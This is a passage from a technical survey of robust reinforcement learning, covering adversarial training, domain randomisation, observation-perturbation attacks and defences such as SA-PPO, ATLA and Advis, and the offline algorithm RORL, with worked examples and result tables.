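where the agent sets u = −Kx and the adversary sets w = −Lx. Each step therefore multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The agent tries to minimise the total of x² + u² − 2.07w², and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term charges the adversary for its disturbance, much like the bonus in Morimoto and Doya's method. The solution is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, where the multiplier is 0.36.

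Two reasonable starting points fail, even with exact gradients:

- **K = −4.6, L = 0.** The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. But as the adversary raises L, the cost grows without limit, and at L = 2.47 the multiplier reaches 1. The adversary has no finite best response to this policy, and its updates drive the system out of control.
- **K = −6.6, L = 0.** The adversary does have a best response, L = −2.56, and the system stays stable with a multiplier of −0.65. The agent then trains against this fixed L and weakens its control until the multiplier reaches 1. The charge for the disturbance counts in the agent's favour and grows with the state, so the agent can lower its cost without limit by letting the state explode.

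Zhang and colleagues give a remedy for each failure. The starting policy must be *robustly stabilising*, meaning here that every disturbance causes an output smaller than the disturbance, with both measured by the weights in the cost. K = −6.6 meets this condition and K = −4.6 does not. If the starting policy fails it, the designers can first adjust K by gradient steps on the corresponding H-infinity norm. During training, the adversary must compute its full best response before the agent takes one small step, then start again after that step. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps the policy robustly stabilising and converges to the solution.

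Unlike these examples, RARL's experiments cap the adversary's forces instead of penalising them and use episodes of finite length, so the return can't become infinite. The examples still show that alternating updates are not safe in general, because the updates fail even on a system with one state variable and no sampling error.

### Choosing the adversary's strength

An adversary can be too strong even when its force is capped. If it can topple the robot whatever the agent does, every policy gets about the same reward and the agent cannot learn which is better. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic method did worse than standard training on the inverted pendulum, and they suspected that the α they had chosen on the hopper was too large for this task. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement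 Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, explain that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful attack is easier to learn than a stable policy.

Designers can update the adversary less often as well as weaken it. Tessler and colleagues gave the agent ten updates for each update of the probabilistic adversary. When they trained the adversary more than the agent, performance fell, although in theory the order should not matter for the probabilistic version.

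A weak adversary is harder to notice. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return in training may only mean that the adversary is poor, and a low return may mean that the agent is poor. They therefore chose their settings by testing policies without an adversary on models with altered masses and frictions, and kept a separate set of altered models for the final test.

### Domain randomisation

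Many engineers avoid the game altogether. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new physical parameters θ for each episode from a distribution D that the designers choose, and the agent maximises its average return:

max over π of E[ R(π, P_θ) ], with θ drawn from D.

This gives up protection in bad models to improve the average, so the robot stays by the ledge if safe-step probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are equally common in training. The problem grows with the number of parameters. If a robot fails only when three independent parameters all lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, it fails in one training episode out of a thousand, which barely affects the average.

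Domain randomisation often works anyway, because the average and the worst case conflict only if raising the return under one model lowers it under another. If one policy can handle the whole range, maximising the average will find it. The agent also faces a fixed distribution instead of an opponent that changes as it learns, so training can't cycle, and every model it trains on obeys the simulator's physics. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, the adversary population was about as robust as domain randomisation, even though the randomised agents had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used for validation. They add that careless choices of D can produce brittle policies, a problem the population avoids.

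Some methods lie between the average and the worst case. EPOpt draws random simulators but trains only on the fraction in which the agent does worst. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, instead make bad simulators more likely. Their method, RAPO, starts from an ensemble of simulators with different parameters and scores each simulator k by h_k, the average value of the next states it produces. It then draws simulator k with probability proportional to

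(original probability of k) × exp(−βh_k),

where β is as large as a limit on the KL distance from the original probabilities allows. At β = 0 this is domain randomisation, and as β grows it approaches training on the worst simulator alone.

RAPO adds a second adversary that acts at each step. It is a network that predicts the dual variable λ for each state and action, using the dual formula for KL balls from the section on computing the worst case. Its output determines how heavily the agent's value estimate weighs the worst of several sampled next states, whereas RARL's adversary applies forces. Kim and Sreenath argue that adversaries which search for bad models directly can miss the worst one, while the dual formula covers the whole ball by optimising a single number. A wrong λ also makes the estimate too low rather than too high. In the ledge example, the correct λ gives a worst-case next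 value of 3.20, while doubling it gives 3.08 and halving it gives 3.05. But a KL ball adds no next states that the nominal model lacks. The nominal model here is the ensemble, so no choice of λ can account for an effect that all its simulators leave out.

Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and the disturbing forces were up to twice as strong. The table gives tracking errors only for flights that did not crash. PPO is the standard algorithm with no protection.

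| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error, harder test (cm) | Error, training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost no performance in the training range and had by far the smallest error outside it. Its advantage over domain randomisation in avoiding crashes is less certain, because Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, and 20 flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 14%. Domain randomisation crashed about half as often as RARL, which fits the view that average-case training is hard to beat with a single force adversary.

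### Adversaries inside a learned model

Offline reinforcement learning has no simulator for an adversary to disturb. *Model-based* methods first learn a transition model from the dataset, then train the policy on simulated steps from that model. The policy tends to exploit the model's errors, especially for actions that the dataset hardly covers.

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, turns the learned model itself into the adversary. It first fits the model to the data, then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and adjusting the model to minimise

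c × (the policy's return in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the dataset),

where c is a small positive weight. The likelihood term takes the place of a radius. Making a transition worse is expensive if the dataset contains many examples of it and nearly free if it contains none, so the model becomes pessimistic mainly where the data are thin.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RRPI, an algorithm that chooses among transition models instead of altering them. RRPI trains an ensemble of models on the same data, and each value update uses the model that gives the lowest target for that state and action. This minimum is close to the ordinary estimate where data are plentiful and the models agree, but falls further below it where data are scarce and the models disagree. RRPI also penalises each new policy for its KL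 divergence from the previous one. Lin and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the worst-case return never falls from one policy to the next.

To check whether the minimum matters, they replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, which amounts to domain randomisation over the ensemble. The score fell on all 18 datasets from simulated robots. The drops ranged from 1% for a half-cheetah with expert data to 72% for a hopper with data from random actions, with a median of about 10%. The spread between training runs also grew, by factors of 1.4 to 34. These factors are rough because each dataset had only four runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a lower score on all 18.

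This result concerns errors in a learned model. Lin and colleagues evaluated the policies in the same simulated environments that produced the data, so the scores don't measure how well RRPI would perform if the robot later became heavier.

### Adding robustness after training

An agent with a learned model can also search for worst cases while it acts. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) applies this to a trained agent without changing its networks. Before each action, the agent simulates several candidate plans in its learned model. After every simulated step, it uses a few gradient steps to move the predicted next state, within a given radius, towards the point where its value function is lowest. It then takes the first action of the plan that does best under these disturbances. Designers can choose the radius, and with it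 the degree of caution, after training.

The simulation stops early wherever an ensemble of learned models disagrees too much. Without this safeguard, the method did worse than the unprotected agent on a simulated robot arm. The full method's performance declined less than the unprotected agent's when Herremans and colleagues altered the arm's damping and gear ratio, or a hopper's torso mass and friction. Planning without the disturbances gave a good part of this benefit for the arm, but for the hopper the benefit usually came from the disturbances.

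The value function is the method's weak point because it comes from ordinary training, which leaves out anything that might go wrong later. In the ledge example, it gives the start state a value of 5.26. A robot that looks one step ahead using this value moves to the floor as soon as the worst-case chance of a safe step falls below 0.873, while the true max-min policy stays by the ledge down to 0.833. The ordinary value overstates the return lost in a fall, because the robot's future return is lower under worst-case dynamics. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that longer simulations make the estimates more pessimistic but do not necessarily bring them closer to the true worst case.

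Planning also delays each action, by 0.015 seconds for the arm and 0.09 seconds for the hopper on a fast graphics card. The hopper's simulated control step lasts only 0.008 seconds, so planning would be too slow for a real hopper, and late commands are a separate kind of mismatch.

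## Robustness to noisy or manipulated observations

The adversaries in this section change only the observations that the robot's policy receives, unlike those in the last section, which change what happens to the robot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced the usual model of this problem, the *state-adversarial MDP*. When the true state is s, the adversary picks an observation ŝ from a set B(s) of nearby states. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment still transitions from s. In most experiments, B(s) contains every state whose inputs, normalised to a common scale, each differ from their true values by at most ε.

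For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value obeys

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This update is a contraction, so repeated sweeps find the worst case of any given policy.

The adversary can only make the policy take an action it would have taken in some neighbouring state in B(s); it can't make the ledge icier. The harm it can do therefore depends on the policy, and if the policy acts the same way throughout B(s), the adversary can't change the action taken in s. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the uncertainty set is the same for every policy.

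### Policies with and without memory

The 2020 paper includes a small example with three states. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next, and the third state leads back to the first. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

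| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy would earn 100 from every state if it observed the true state, but the adversary can make it take the wrong action every time. No memoryless policy is best from every state. To guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay, regardless of what it observes, but it then earns nothing from state 1, where flipping the coin guarantees 50. A similar conflict arose when the adversary chose one unknown number that affected both states A and B, but here the conflict arises because the agent cannot tell the states apart, so its own choice applies in all of them.

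An agent with memory can avoid most of the loss in this example if it can see its rewards. It first stays for one step. If it earns 1, it keeps staying. If it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves on and then stays. This guarantees a return of 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other states.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) defines an optimal robust policy as one whose worst-case value is the highest possible in every state at once. The three-state example shows that no memoryless policy is guaranteed to meet this definition. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), argues that such failures involve only a few states, with a total volume close to zero in complex tasks. With those states set aside, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one. This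 is reassuring for small ε, but the excluded states could still matter if they form a thin strip along a ledge, where a wrong action does the most harm.

### Limiting changes in the policy

An agent that acts almost the same way on neighbouring observations loses little to the adversary. The 2020 paper proves that the largest loss in value from any state is at most

α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward).

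D is the total variation distance between the two action distributions. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 182 but no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if D stays below 0.055 everywhere. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.005.

Its main use is to suggest a training penalty. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix C, as PPO usually does for robots. The penalty is then

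½ Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

summed over visited states. Each term is the largest KL divergence that the adversary can cause in that state. Adding a multiple κ of this penalty to PPO's loss gives SA-PPO. For agents that pick from a short list of actions, the corresponding penalty applies when some false observation would make another action look best. RORL, the subject of the next section, also smooths the Q function itself.

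The inner maximum is hard to compute because the gradient is zero at ŝ = s, so ordinary gradient ascent starting there does not move. One solution is to add random noise to the steps, as in Langevin sampling, although the ascent may still miss the maximum. Another is *convex relaxation*, which bounds the network's output by replacing each nonlinear unit with simple upper and lower bounds. The resulting estimate may be larger than the true maximum.

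On a simulated humanoid, the strongest attack in the 2020 tests cut PPO's return from 5271 to 884. SA-PPO with noisy ascent scored 6624 without an attack and 6074 under the strongest one. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. Attacking half of the training steps reduced a hopper's return to 174 even in tests without an attack, compared with 3168 for ordinary PPO.

Researchers still use the penalty. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines it with a second smoothness penalty and with attacks on a fraction of the training observations. The attacks target a frozen copy of an earlier policy, so they don't shift each time the agent's policy is updated.

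### Attacks used as tests

Once a policy is trained, researchers usually test it with several standard disturbances:

- *Random noise* draws ŝ uniformly from B(s).
- The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack picks the ŝ that maximises the KL divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ).
- The *critic attack* picks the ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state of the action that the false observation provokes.

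The critic attack depends on the quality of its Q function. PPO doesn't learn one, so early tests used the ŝ with the lowest state value V(ŝ). This observation looks like a bad state, but the action it provokes may be harmless in the true state. *Robust Sarsa* instead learns a new Q function from runs of the trained policy, with a penalty on large changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Against PPO on the hopper, this attack cut the return to 779, compared with 2757 without the penalty.

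These attacks are also not designed to make the agent fall several steps later. MAD ignores the consequences of the actions it causes, and the critic attack uses a Q function that assumes the agent receives true observations from the next step on.

### Training against a learned adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) turned the attack into a reinforcement learning problem. If the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the states are the true states, the actions are the observations the adversary can show the agent, and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard algorithm can therefore train an adversary network without access to the policy's gradients. The network outputs a change to the observation, and the algorithm clips the perturbed observation to B(s).

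The agent's problem is harder because it faces a *partially observable* MDP, in which the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions. In RARL, an agent training against a fixed adversary sees the true state, so it still faces an ordinary MDP. In one test on a small grid containing traps, the adversary could make each cell look like a neighbouring one. The policy that was optimal without an adversary repeatedly ran into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed for this fixed adversary, came close to the full reward. Neither policy used a neural network, so a badly fitted network did not cause the failure. However, a different adversary might find another weakness in the controller.

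The ATLA training method updates the agent and the adversary in turn, as RARL does, but with PPO. The agent learns from the observations it is shown, not the true states. In the recurrent version, the policy is an LSTM, a network that carries information from earlier steps. The fullest version, which this report calls ATLA-SA, adds SA-PPO's penalty.

The researchers trained 21 agents for each setting, ranked them by their return under four simpler attacks, and selected the median agent. They then trained 100 to 200 new adversaries against that agent with different learning rates and other hyperparameters. The table gives the lowest average return under any attack.

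| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| ATLA-SA | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

The scores are negative where the adversary made the robot run backwards. An LSTM alone gave little protection, so memory helps mainly when the agent has learned how to use it. ATLA without memory scored below SA-PPO on all four robots, although the paper's text reports the opposite for the hopper and the walker. On the ant, which has 111 inputs, the smoothness penalty mattered far more than the adversary.

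ATLA-SA was the most robust method on every robot, and it kept most of PPO's return in tests without an attack (for example, 5359 against 5687 on the ant). The experiment doesn't show how much the adversary contributed to these results, because it didn't include an LSTM agent trained with the penalty but without an adversary.

### Estimating the worst case from ordinary runs

Training an adversary takes extra simulation, and SA-PPO's penalty treats each state separately, so it doesn't account for how errors combine to cause a fall. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) proposes Advis, which avoids both problems by estimating the worst-case return from the runs that the agent already collects.

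Convex relaxation first gives limits on how far the adversary can shift the policy's output. From these, Advis computes a worst-case probability for each action the agent took, as low as possible for actions that turned out better than average and as high as possible for the rest. It then reweights each recorded run by

product over steps of (worst-case probability of the action taken) / (actual probability).

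For example, suppose the agent takes a good action worth 1 with probability 0.8 and a bad one worth 0 otherwise, and a false observation can lower the probability of the good action to 0.6. Runs with the good action get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and runs with the bad action get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The reweighted average return is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which equals the expected return under the false observation, even though the agent saw only true observations in these runs.

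The weights multiply across steps. Ten good actions give a weight of 0.06 and ten bad ones give 1024, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Advis limits this by using short windows of each run, normalising the weights and raising ε gradually during training. The estimate is also rough because, with continuous actions, Advis may use a different shift for each possible action. The worst-case probabilities therefore need not add up to 1 and may not match any real attack.

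Andam and colleagues tested each trained agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies used 30 to 216. They found that the attacker settings that worked best against one defence often worked poorly against another, so testing with few attackers can make an agent look more robust than it is. The table shows returns without an attack and under the most harmful attacker.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
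|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4781 → 4111 | 2600 → 1569 | 4627 → 2155 |
| SA-PPO | 4903 → 3796 | 3555 → 1129 | 6129 → 401 |
| ATLA without memory | 5401 → 343 | 3261 → 869 | 6132 → 222 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, including when compared with three methods not shown here, and trained in about three-quarters of SA-PPO's time at a similar batch size. The tradeoff was lower returns on the hopper and walker when there was no attack. On the walker, Advis also led only against the very strongest attackers, and SA-PPO did better when returns were averaged over any share of the worst attackers larger than about 2%.

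SA-PPO's worst-case score on the walker was 2908 in the 2021 tests but 401 in those by Andam and colleagues. Their use of more attackers may explain part of the drop, but they also rewrote the code and used a newer simulator. They left out ATLA-SA because they tested ATLA without an LSTM or the smoothness penalty to isolate the effect of each method.

### Do small balls resemble sensor error?

Real sensors rarely err by a small, freshly chosen amount on every input at once. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists noise, spikes, calibration errors, loss of accuracy and drift as the faults that engineers have documented. For spacecraft, *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) models a gyroscope's error as a steadily growing offset, b₀ + rt, and a star tracker's dropout as a reading frozen at its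 last value. At full severity, *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) shifts a single input by three standard deviations and leaves the others correct, whereas the hopper tests above shift all eleven inputs together, but by at most 0.075 on the normalised scale.

The worst case over the ball B(s) includes every sequence of errors that stays inside it, so it covers slow drift and constant offsets if they are small, but not a large fault in one sensor. It is also a poor guide to performance under ordinary noise. In the 2021 tests, random noise from the ball lowered PPO's return on the ant from 5687 to 5261, while the learned adversary lowered it to −872.

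For long outages, memory may matter more than smoothness, because a frozen reading carries no new information. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites earlier work in which LSTM policies outperformed both memoryless networks and classical filters under sensor dropout, and notes that most studies test artificial noise but not prolonged outages.

Several researchers have changed the set itself. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, formally defined errors that are linked from one step to the next, and trained agents by looking for an approximate equilibrium of the resulting game. In February 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, applied the idea to agents that must also keep a safety cost, such as time spent in a danger zone, below a limit. If pₜ is the error at step t, their adversary must satisfy

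‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ εₜ, with εₜ = εₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖ and α between 0 and 1,

so the error can't jump at first, but the permitted change grows over time. TCRL trains a critic for the worst-case cost, whose target is the current cost plus the discounted highest cost among the actions that a false observation could provoke next. Two further constraints keep successive rewards weakly correlated and their distribution stable, so that an attacker finds them harder to predict.

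Xu and colleagues tested four tasks with a simulated ball and car. Under their time-linked attacker, TCRL's average cost was between 0.2 and 3.8, compared with 2.7 to 242 for an unprotected agent. In all four tasks, TCRL incurred higher costs, from 0.7 to 15.6, under an attacker that maximised cost with no link between steps, and an agent trained against that attacker did better there than TCRL. Linked errors make the test more realistic, but they give an attacker fewer options under the same limit on error size, so an agent that is robust to every sequence of errors within that limit is already robust to linked ones.

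In all four tasks, TCRL's returns were higher under the time-linked attack than without any attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a defensive policy that gives up reward in normal conditions, but it also suggests that a different attacker could have reduced returns much further.

Another proposal, from November 2026, gives each input its own limit, because a policy can tolerate larger errors in some inputs than in others. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error of 0.4 to one input at a time of a hopper trained with PPO. An error in the torso's angle barely changed the return (3584, against 3548 without an error), but the same error in its angular velocity cut the return to 415. Their set allows each input i to be off by up to rᵢ(s), which also varies with the state, since a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than a stable one. They make the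 set as large as possible while keeping the worst-case loss of discounted return below a tolerance β.

Solving this exactly would require knowing which states the attacked robot visits. Chen and colleagues approximate these states with the ones it visits without an attack, and add a penalty for errors that change the policy too much. The largest loss under four attackers stayed within the tolerance β in 77% of 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance. Some of the other losses were far above β, such as a loss of 128 with a tolerance of 40.

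These sets show which sensors a finished policy depends on, but Chen and colleagues have not used them in training. The limits come from the policy's sensitivity rather than from how sensors fail, so a sensor the policy relies on heavily gets a small limit even if its real errors are large. Designers could instead set each limit from the manufacturer's error figures, because a state-adversarial MDP allows B(s) to have any shape.

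## Smoothing the Q function and the policy: RORL

SA-PPO's penalty smooths only the policy, so that the agent acts almost the same way on neighbouring observations. Many algorithms derive the policy from a Q function, and researchers have tried smoothing that as well. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt for fixed datasets, *RORL* (Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning). Their algorithm smooths the Q function and the policy and lowers value estimates in unfamiliar states. When they removed these parts one at a time, smoothing the Q function contributed the least.

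### Smoothness penalties in online learning

RORL takes its smoothing from SR²L, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, proposed mainly to speed up learning. They reasoned that physical systems usually change smoothly from state to state, so a good policy should choose similar actions in similar states. A penalty on abrupt changes then steers training away from many bad networks. Their penalty for a policy is close to SA-PPO's, but uses the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the KL divergences in both directions. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, the two penalties are the same. The version for a Q function is

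average over visited pairs (s, a) of max over ŝ in B(s) of (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))².

Suppose the true state is s but the agent sees ŝ, and Q(s, a) and Q(ŝ, a) differ by at most d for every action a. If the agent picks the action with the highest Q at ŝ, that action's estimated value at s is at most 2d below the best action's, because the estimates for the two actions can each be off by at most d. This bound applies only to estimated values, so if the true value drops sharply at a ledge, a smooth Q function is wrong near the ledge and the agent may lose far more than 2d. The bound also holds only if the Q values are close for every action, while the penalty compares them only for actions the agent has taken.

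SR²L searches for the worst ŝ by taking ten gradient steps from a random point in the ball. Shen and colleagues added the policy penalty to TRPO. They also added each penalty separately to DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic and a deterministic policy. TRPO's average return was higher with the penalty than without it on four simulated robots, with ten runs each. Its returns also fell more slowly with the penalty as the errors from random noise and the MAD attack grew. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Shen and colleagues chose the penalty's radius and weight by grid search and left all other settings at their defaults.

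### Smoothing with a fixed dataset

An offline agent updates Q(s, a) using Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action its current policy would take in the next state s′. The pair (s′, a′) may be *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that the dataset contains nothing like it. If the network overestimates the value of such a pair, the policy shifts towards that action and later updates spread the error to earlier states. An online agent could correct the error by trying the action, but an offline agent can't. Most offline algorithms therefore deliberately underestimate the values of OOD pairs. For example, CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the Q values of actions outside the dataset.

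Smoothing can undo this caution. Suppose every record shows a robot walking safely a few centimetres from a ledge, with Q values around 50, and none shows it going over the edge. A penalty on changes in Q pulls the estimates for states past the edge towards 50, although the true value there is zero. The Q values then no longer steer the policy away from the edge.

Yang and colleagues first showed that a conservative Q function need not be smooth. When they trained CQL on data from a simulated walker and shifted the normalised observations by up to 0.14, the Q values changed sharply. A smoothing loss reduced these changes and raised CQL's returns under attack. Smoothing helped two other offline algorithms much less. With IQL, which avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset, it helped slightly on a walker and a hopper and had little effect on a half-cheetah. With EDAC, which trains an ensemble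 of critics and encourages them to differ, it helped a little under the largest attacks but harmed performance considerably under smaller ones.

### How RORL trains its critics

RORL extends SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm that gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. It trains ten critics from different random starting points. For each recorded step, every critic moves towards the target

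r + γ [ min over j of Q′ⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ],

where the policy draws a′, Q′ⱼ is a slowly updated copy of critic j, and α sets the size of the bonus. Like RRPI's minimum over learned transition models, this minimum is most pessimistic where the data are scarce and the critics disagree. If the ten estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, their minimum would lie about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average.

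**The smoothing loss.** For each recorded pair (s, a), RORL draws 10 or 20 random states from the ball around s and keeps the one with the largest loss. Let δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a). The loss is

(1 − τ)δ² if δ is positive, and τδ² if δ is negative,

with τ = 0.2. Suppose Q(s, a) = 10, and the draws include one state with an estimate of 12 and another with an estimate of 7. The rise of 2 has a loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the drop of 3 has a loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. RORL therefore keeps the state with the rise and reduces that difference, even though the drop is larger. In general, a drop must be twice as large as a rise to have the same loss. The reason for the asymmetry is that an overestimate can draw the policy away from the data, while an underestimate only makes it more cautious.

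RORL's performance depends on τ. On the walker dataset, τ = 0 gave poor results even without an attack, and τ = 0.5 and τ = 1 did worse than leaving out Q smoothing. Yang and colleagues explain that a very small τ can cause overestimates for recorded state-action pairs. This is plausible because training can close the gap between Q(ŝ, a) and Q(s, a) by lowering the first or raising the second.

Random draws are a weak way to find the worst state. If a critic's estimate depended linearly and equally on all 17 of the walker's inputs, the best of 20 draws would on average produce less than a third of the largest possible change. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that used gradient steps half of the time. It took about two and a half times as long to train, and its policies were about as robust.

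**The disagreement penalty.** RORL also draws neighbouring states ŝ and has the current policy choose an action â in each. The standard deviation of the ten critics' estimates, u(ŝ, â), measures how unfamiliar the pair is. Each critic i then moves towards

Qᵢ(ŝ, â) − λu(ŝ, â),

which RORL treats as a fixed number during the update. For example, if five critics estimate 6 and the other five estimate 4, then u = 1. With λ = 1, the targets are 5 and 3. If the critics still disagree at the next update, the targets fall again, and only training on the recorded steps holds the estimates up. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce λ during training on many datasets, because too strong a penalty can make the whole Q function negative.

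An earlier algorithm, PBRL, applies the same kind of penalty to unfamiliar actions, but only in recorded states. RORL extends the penalty to perturbed states, where smoothing might otherwise spread high values.

**The combined objective.** Each critic minimises the average over recorded steps of

(target − Q(s, a))² + β_Q × smoothing loss + β_ood × disagreement loss,

where the disagreement loss is the squared distance from the lowered targets. The policy minimises the average of

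− min over j of Qⱼ(s, a) + α log π(a | s) + β_P × max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D is the Jeffreys divergence. RORL finds the worst ŝ here by random draws too, and each of the three losses has its own radius.

For the simulated walking robots, β_P ranges from 0.1 to 1 and β_ood from 0 to 0.5, while β_Q is always 0.0001, which smooths the Q function very weakly. With τ = 0.2, a rise in Q between neighbouring states adds no more loss than a Bellman error (the gap between the target and Q) that is less than 1% as large as the rise.

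### What the theory proves

Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified RORL in a *linear MDP*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d features φ(s, a). The Q function is then linear in the features too, and the algorithm can fit it by least squares. The uncertainty of the fit depends on the matrix

Λ = Σ φφᵀ over recorded pairs + Σ φφᵀ over OOD pairs + Σ (average over ŝ of ΔΔᵀ) over recorded pairs,

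where Δ = φ(ŝ, a) − φ(s, a). The sum of the ΔΔᵀ terms comes from the smoothing loss and is absent in PBRL. In both algorithms, the uncertainty penalty for a pair with features φ is

c √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where c depends on the number of features, the length of the episode and the required confidence. The policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most the expected sum of these penalties along the optimal policy's path. The smoothing term makes Λ larger and the penalties smaller, so RORL has a tighter bound than PBRL.

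This requires a full-rank condition, namely that the differences Δ span all d dimensions for at least one recorded pair. Smoothing then adds information in every direction of the feature space. Without this condition, Λ may not be invertible, because a dataset and its immediate surroundings can leave some directions uncovered. The analysis of PBRL assumed that the OOD pairs cover every direction, which Yang and colleagues consider unachievable in practice.

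If the features are the state's own inputs and each input shifts independently by up to ε, smoothing over m recorded pairs adds about mε²/3 to Λ in every direction. For a million records and ε = 0.01, this is about 33, roughly the effect of 33 extra observations in each direction. Smoothing would then limit the penalty for a feature of length 1 that never appears in the data to 0.17c, when it would otherwise be unlimited. These figures use the simplified algorithm's weight of 1 for the smoothing loss. At RORL's actual weight of 0.0001, the 33 falls to 0.0033 and the limit on the penalty rises to 17c, so smoothing alone would hardly tighten the bound.

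The proof also relies on two idealisations:

- **Known targets for OOD pairs.** The proof sets the target for each OOD pair to its exact Bellman value, computed from the true rewards and transition probabilities. An offline learner doesn't know these. RORL instead uses its own estimate minus the disagreement penalty.
- **Approximate smoothness.** One of the error terms vanishes only if neighbouring states have the same Bellman value. Yang and colleagues treat this term as approximately zero because RORL enforces smoothness. But RORL smooths the critic's estimates, and the Bellman values also depend on the real rewards and dynamics. Near a ledge, two states a centimetre apart can have very different Bellman values.

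Smoothing thus adds information by assuming that neighbouring states are alike. This helps where the assumption holds, but elsewhere it introduces a bias that the bound leaves out. The bound also compares returns only when the agent sees the true state, so it doesn't show that RORL is robust to noisy observations.

### Performance without attacks

Yang and colleagues tested RORL on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. The data came from a simulated half-cheetah, hopper and walker, controlled by policies that ranged from random to expert. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and each reported score is an average over four training runs.

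| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RORL | 85.7 |
| EDAC, 10 to 50 critics | 82.9 |
| PBRL | 74.4 |
| EDAC, ten critics | 71.2 |
| CQL | 70.2 |
| SAC, ten critics | 50.8 |

In 2022 these were among the best results on D4RL, and RORL needed fewer critics than the full version of EDAC. However, Yang and colleagues chose λ and several other settings separately for each dataset, and the lead of 2.8 points over the full EDAC is small.

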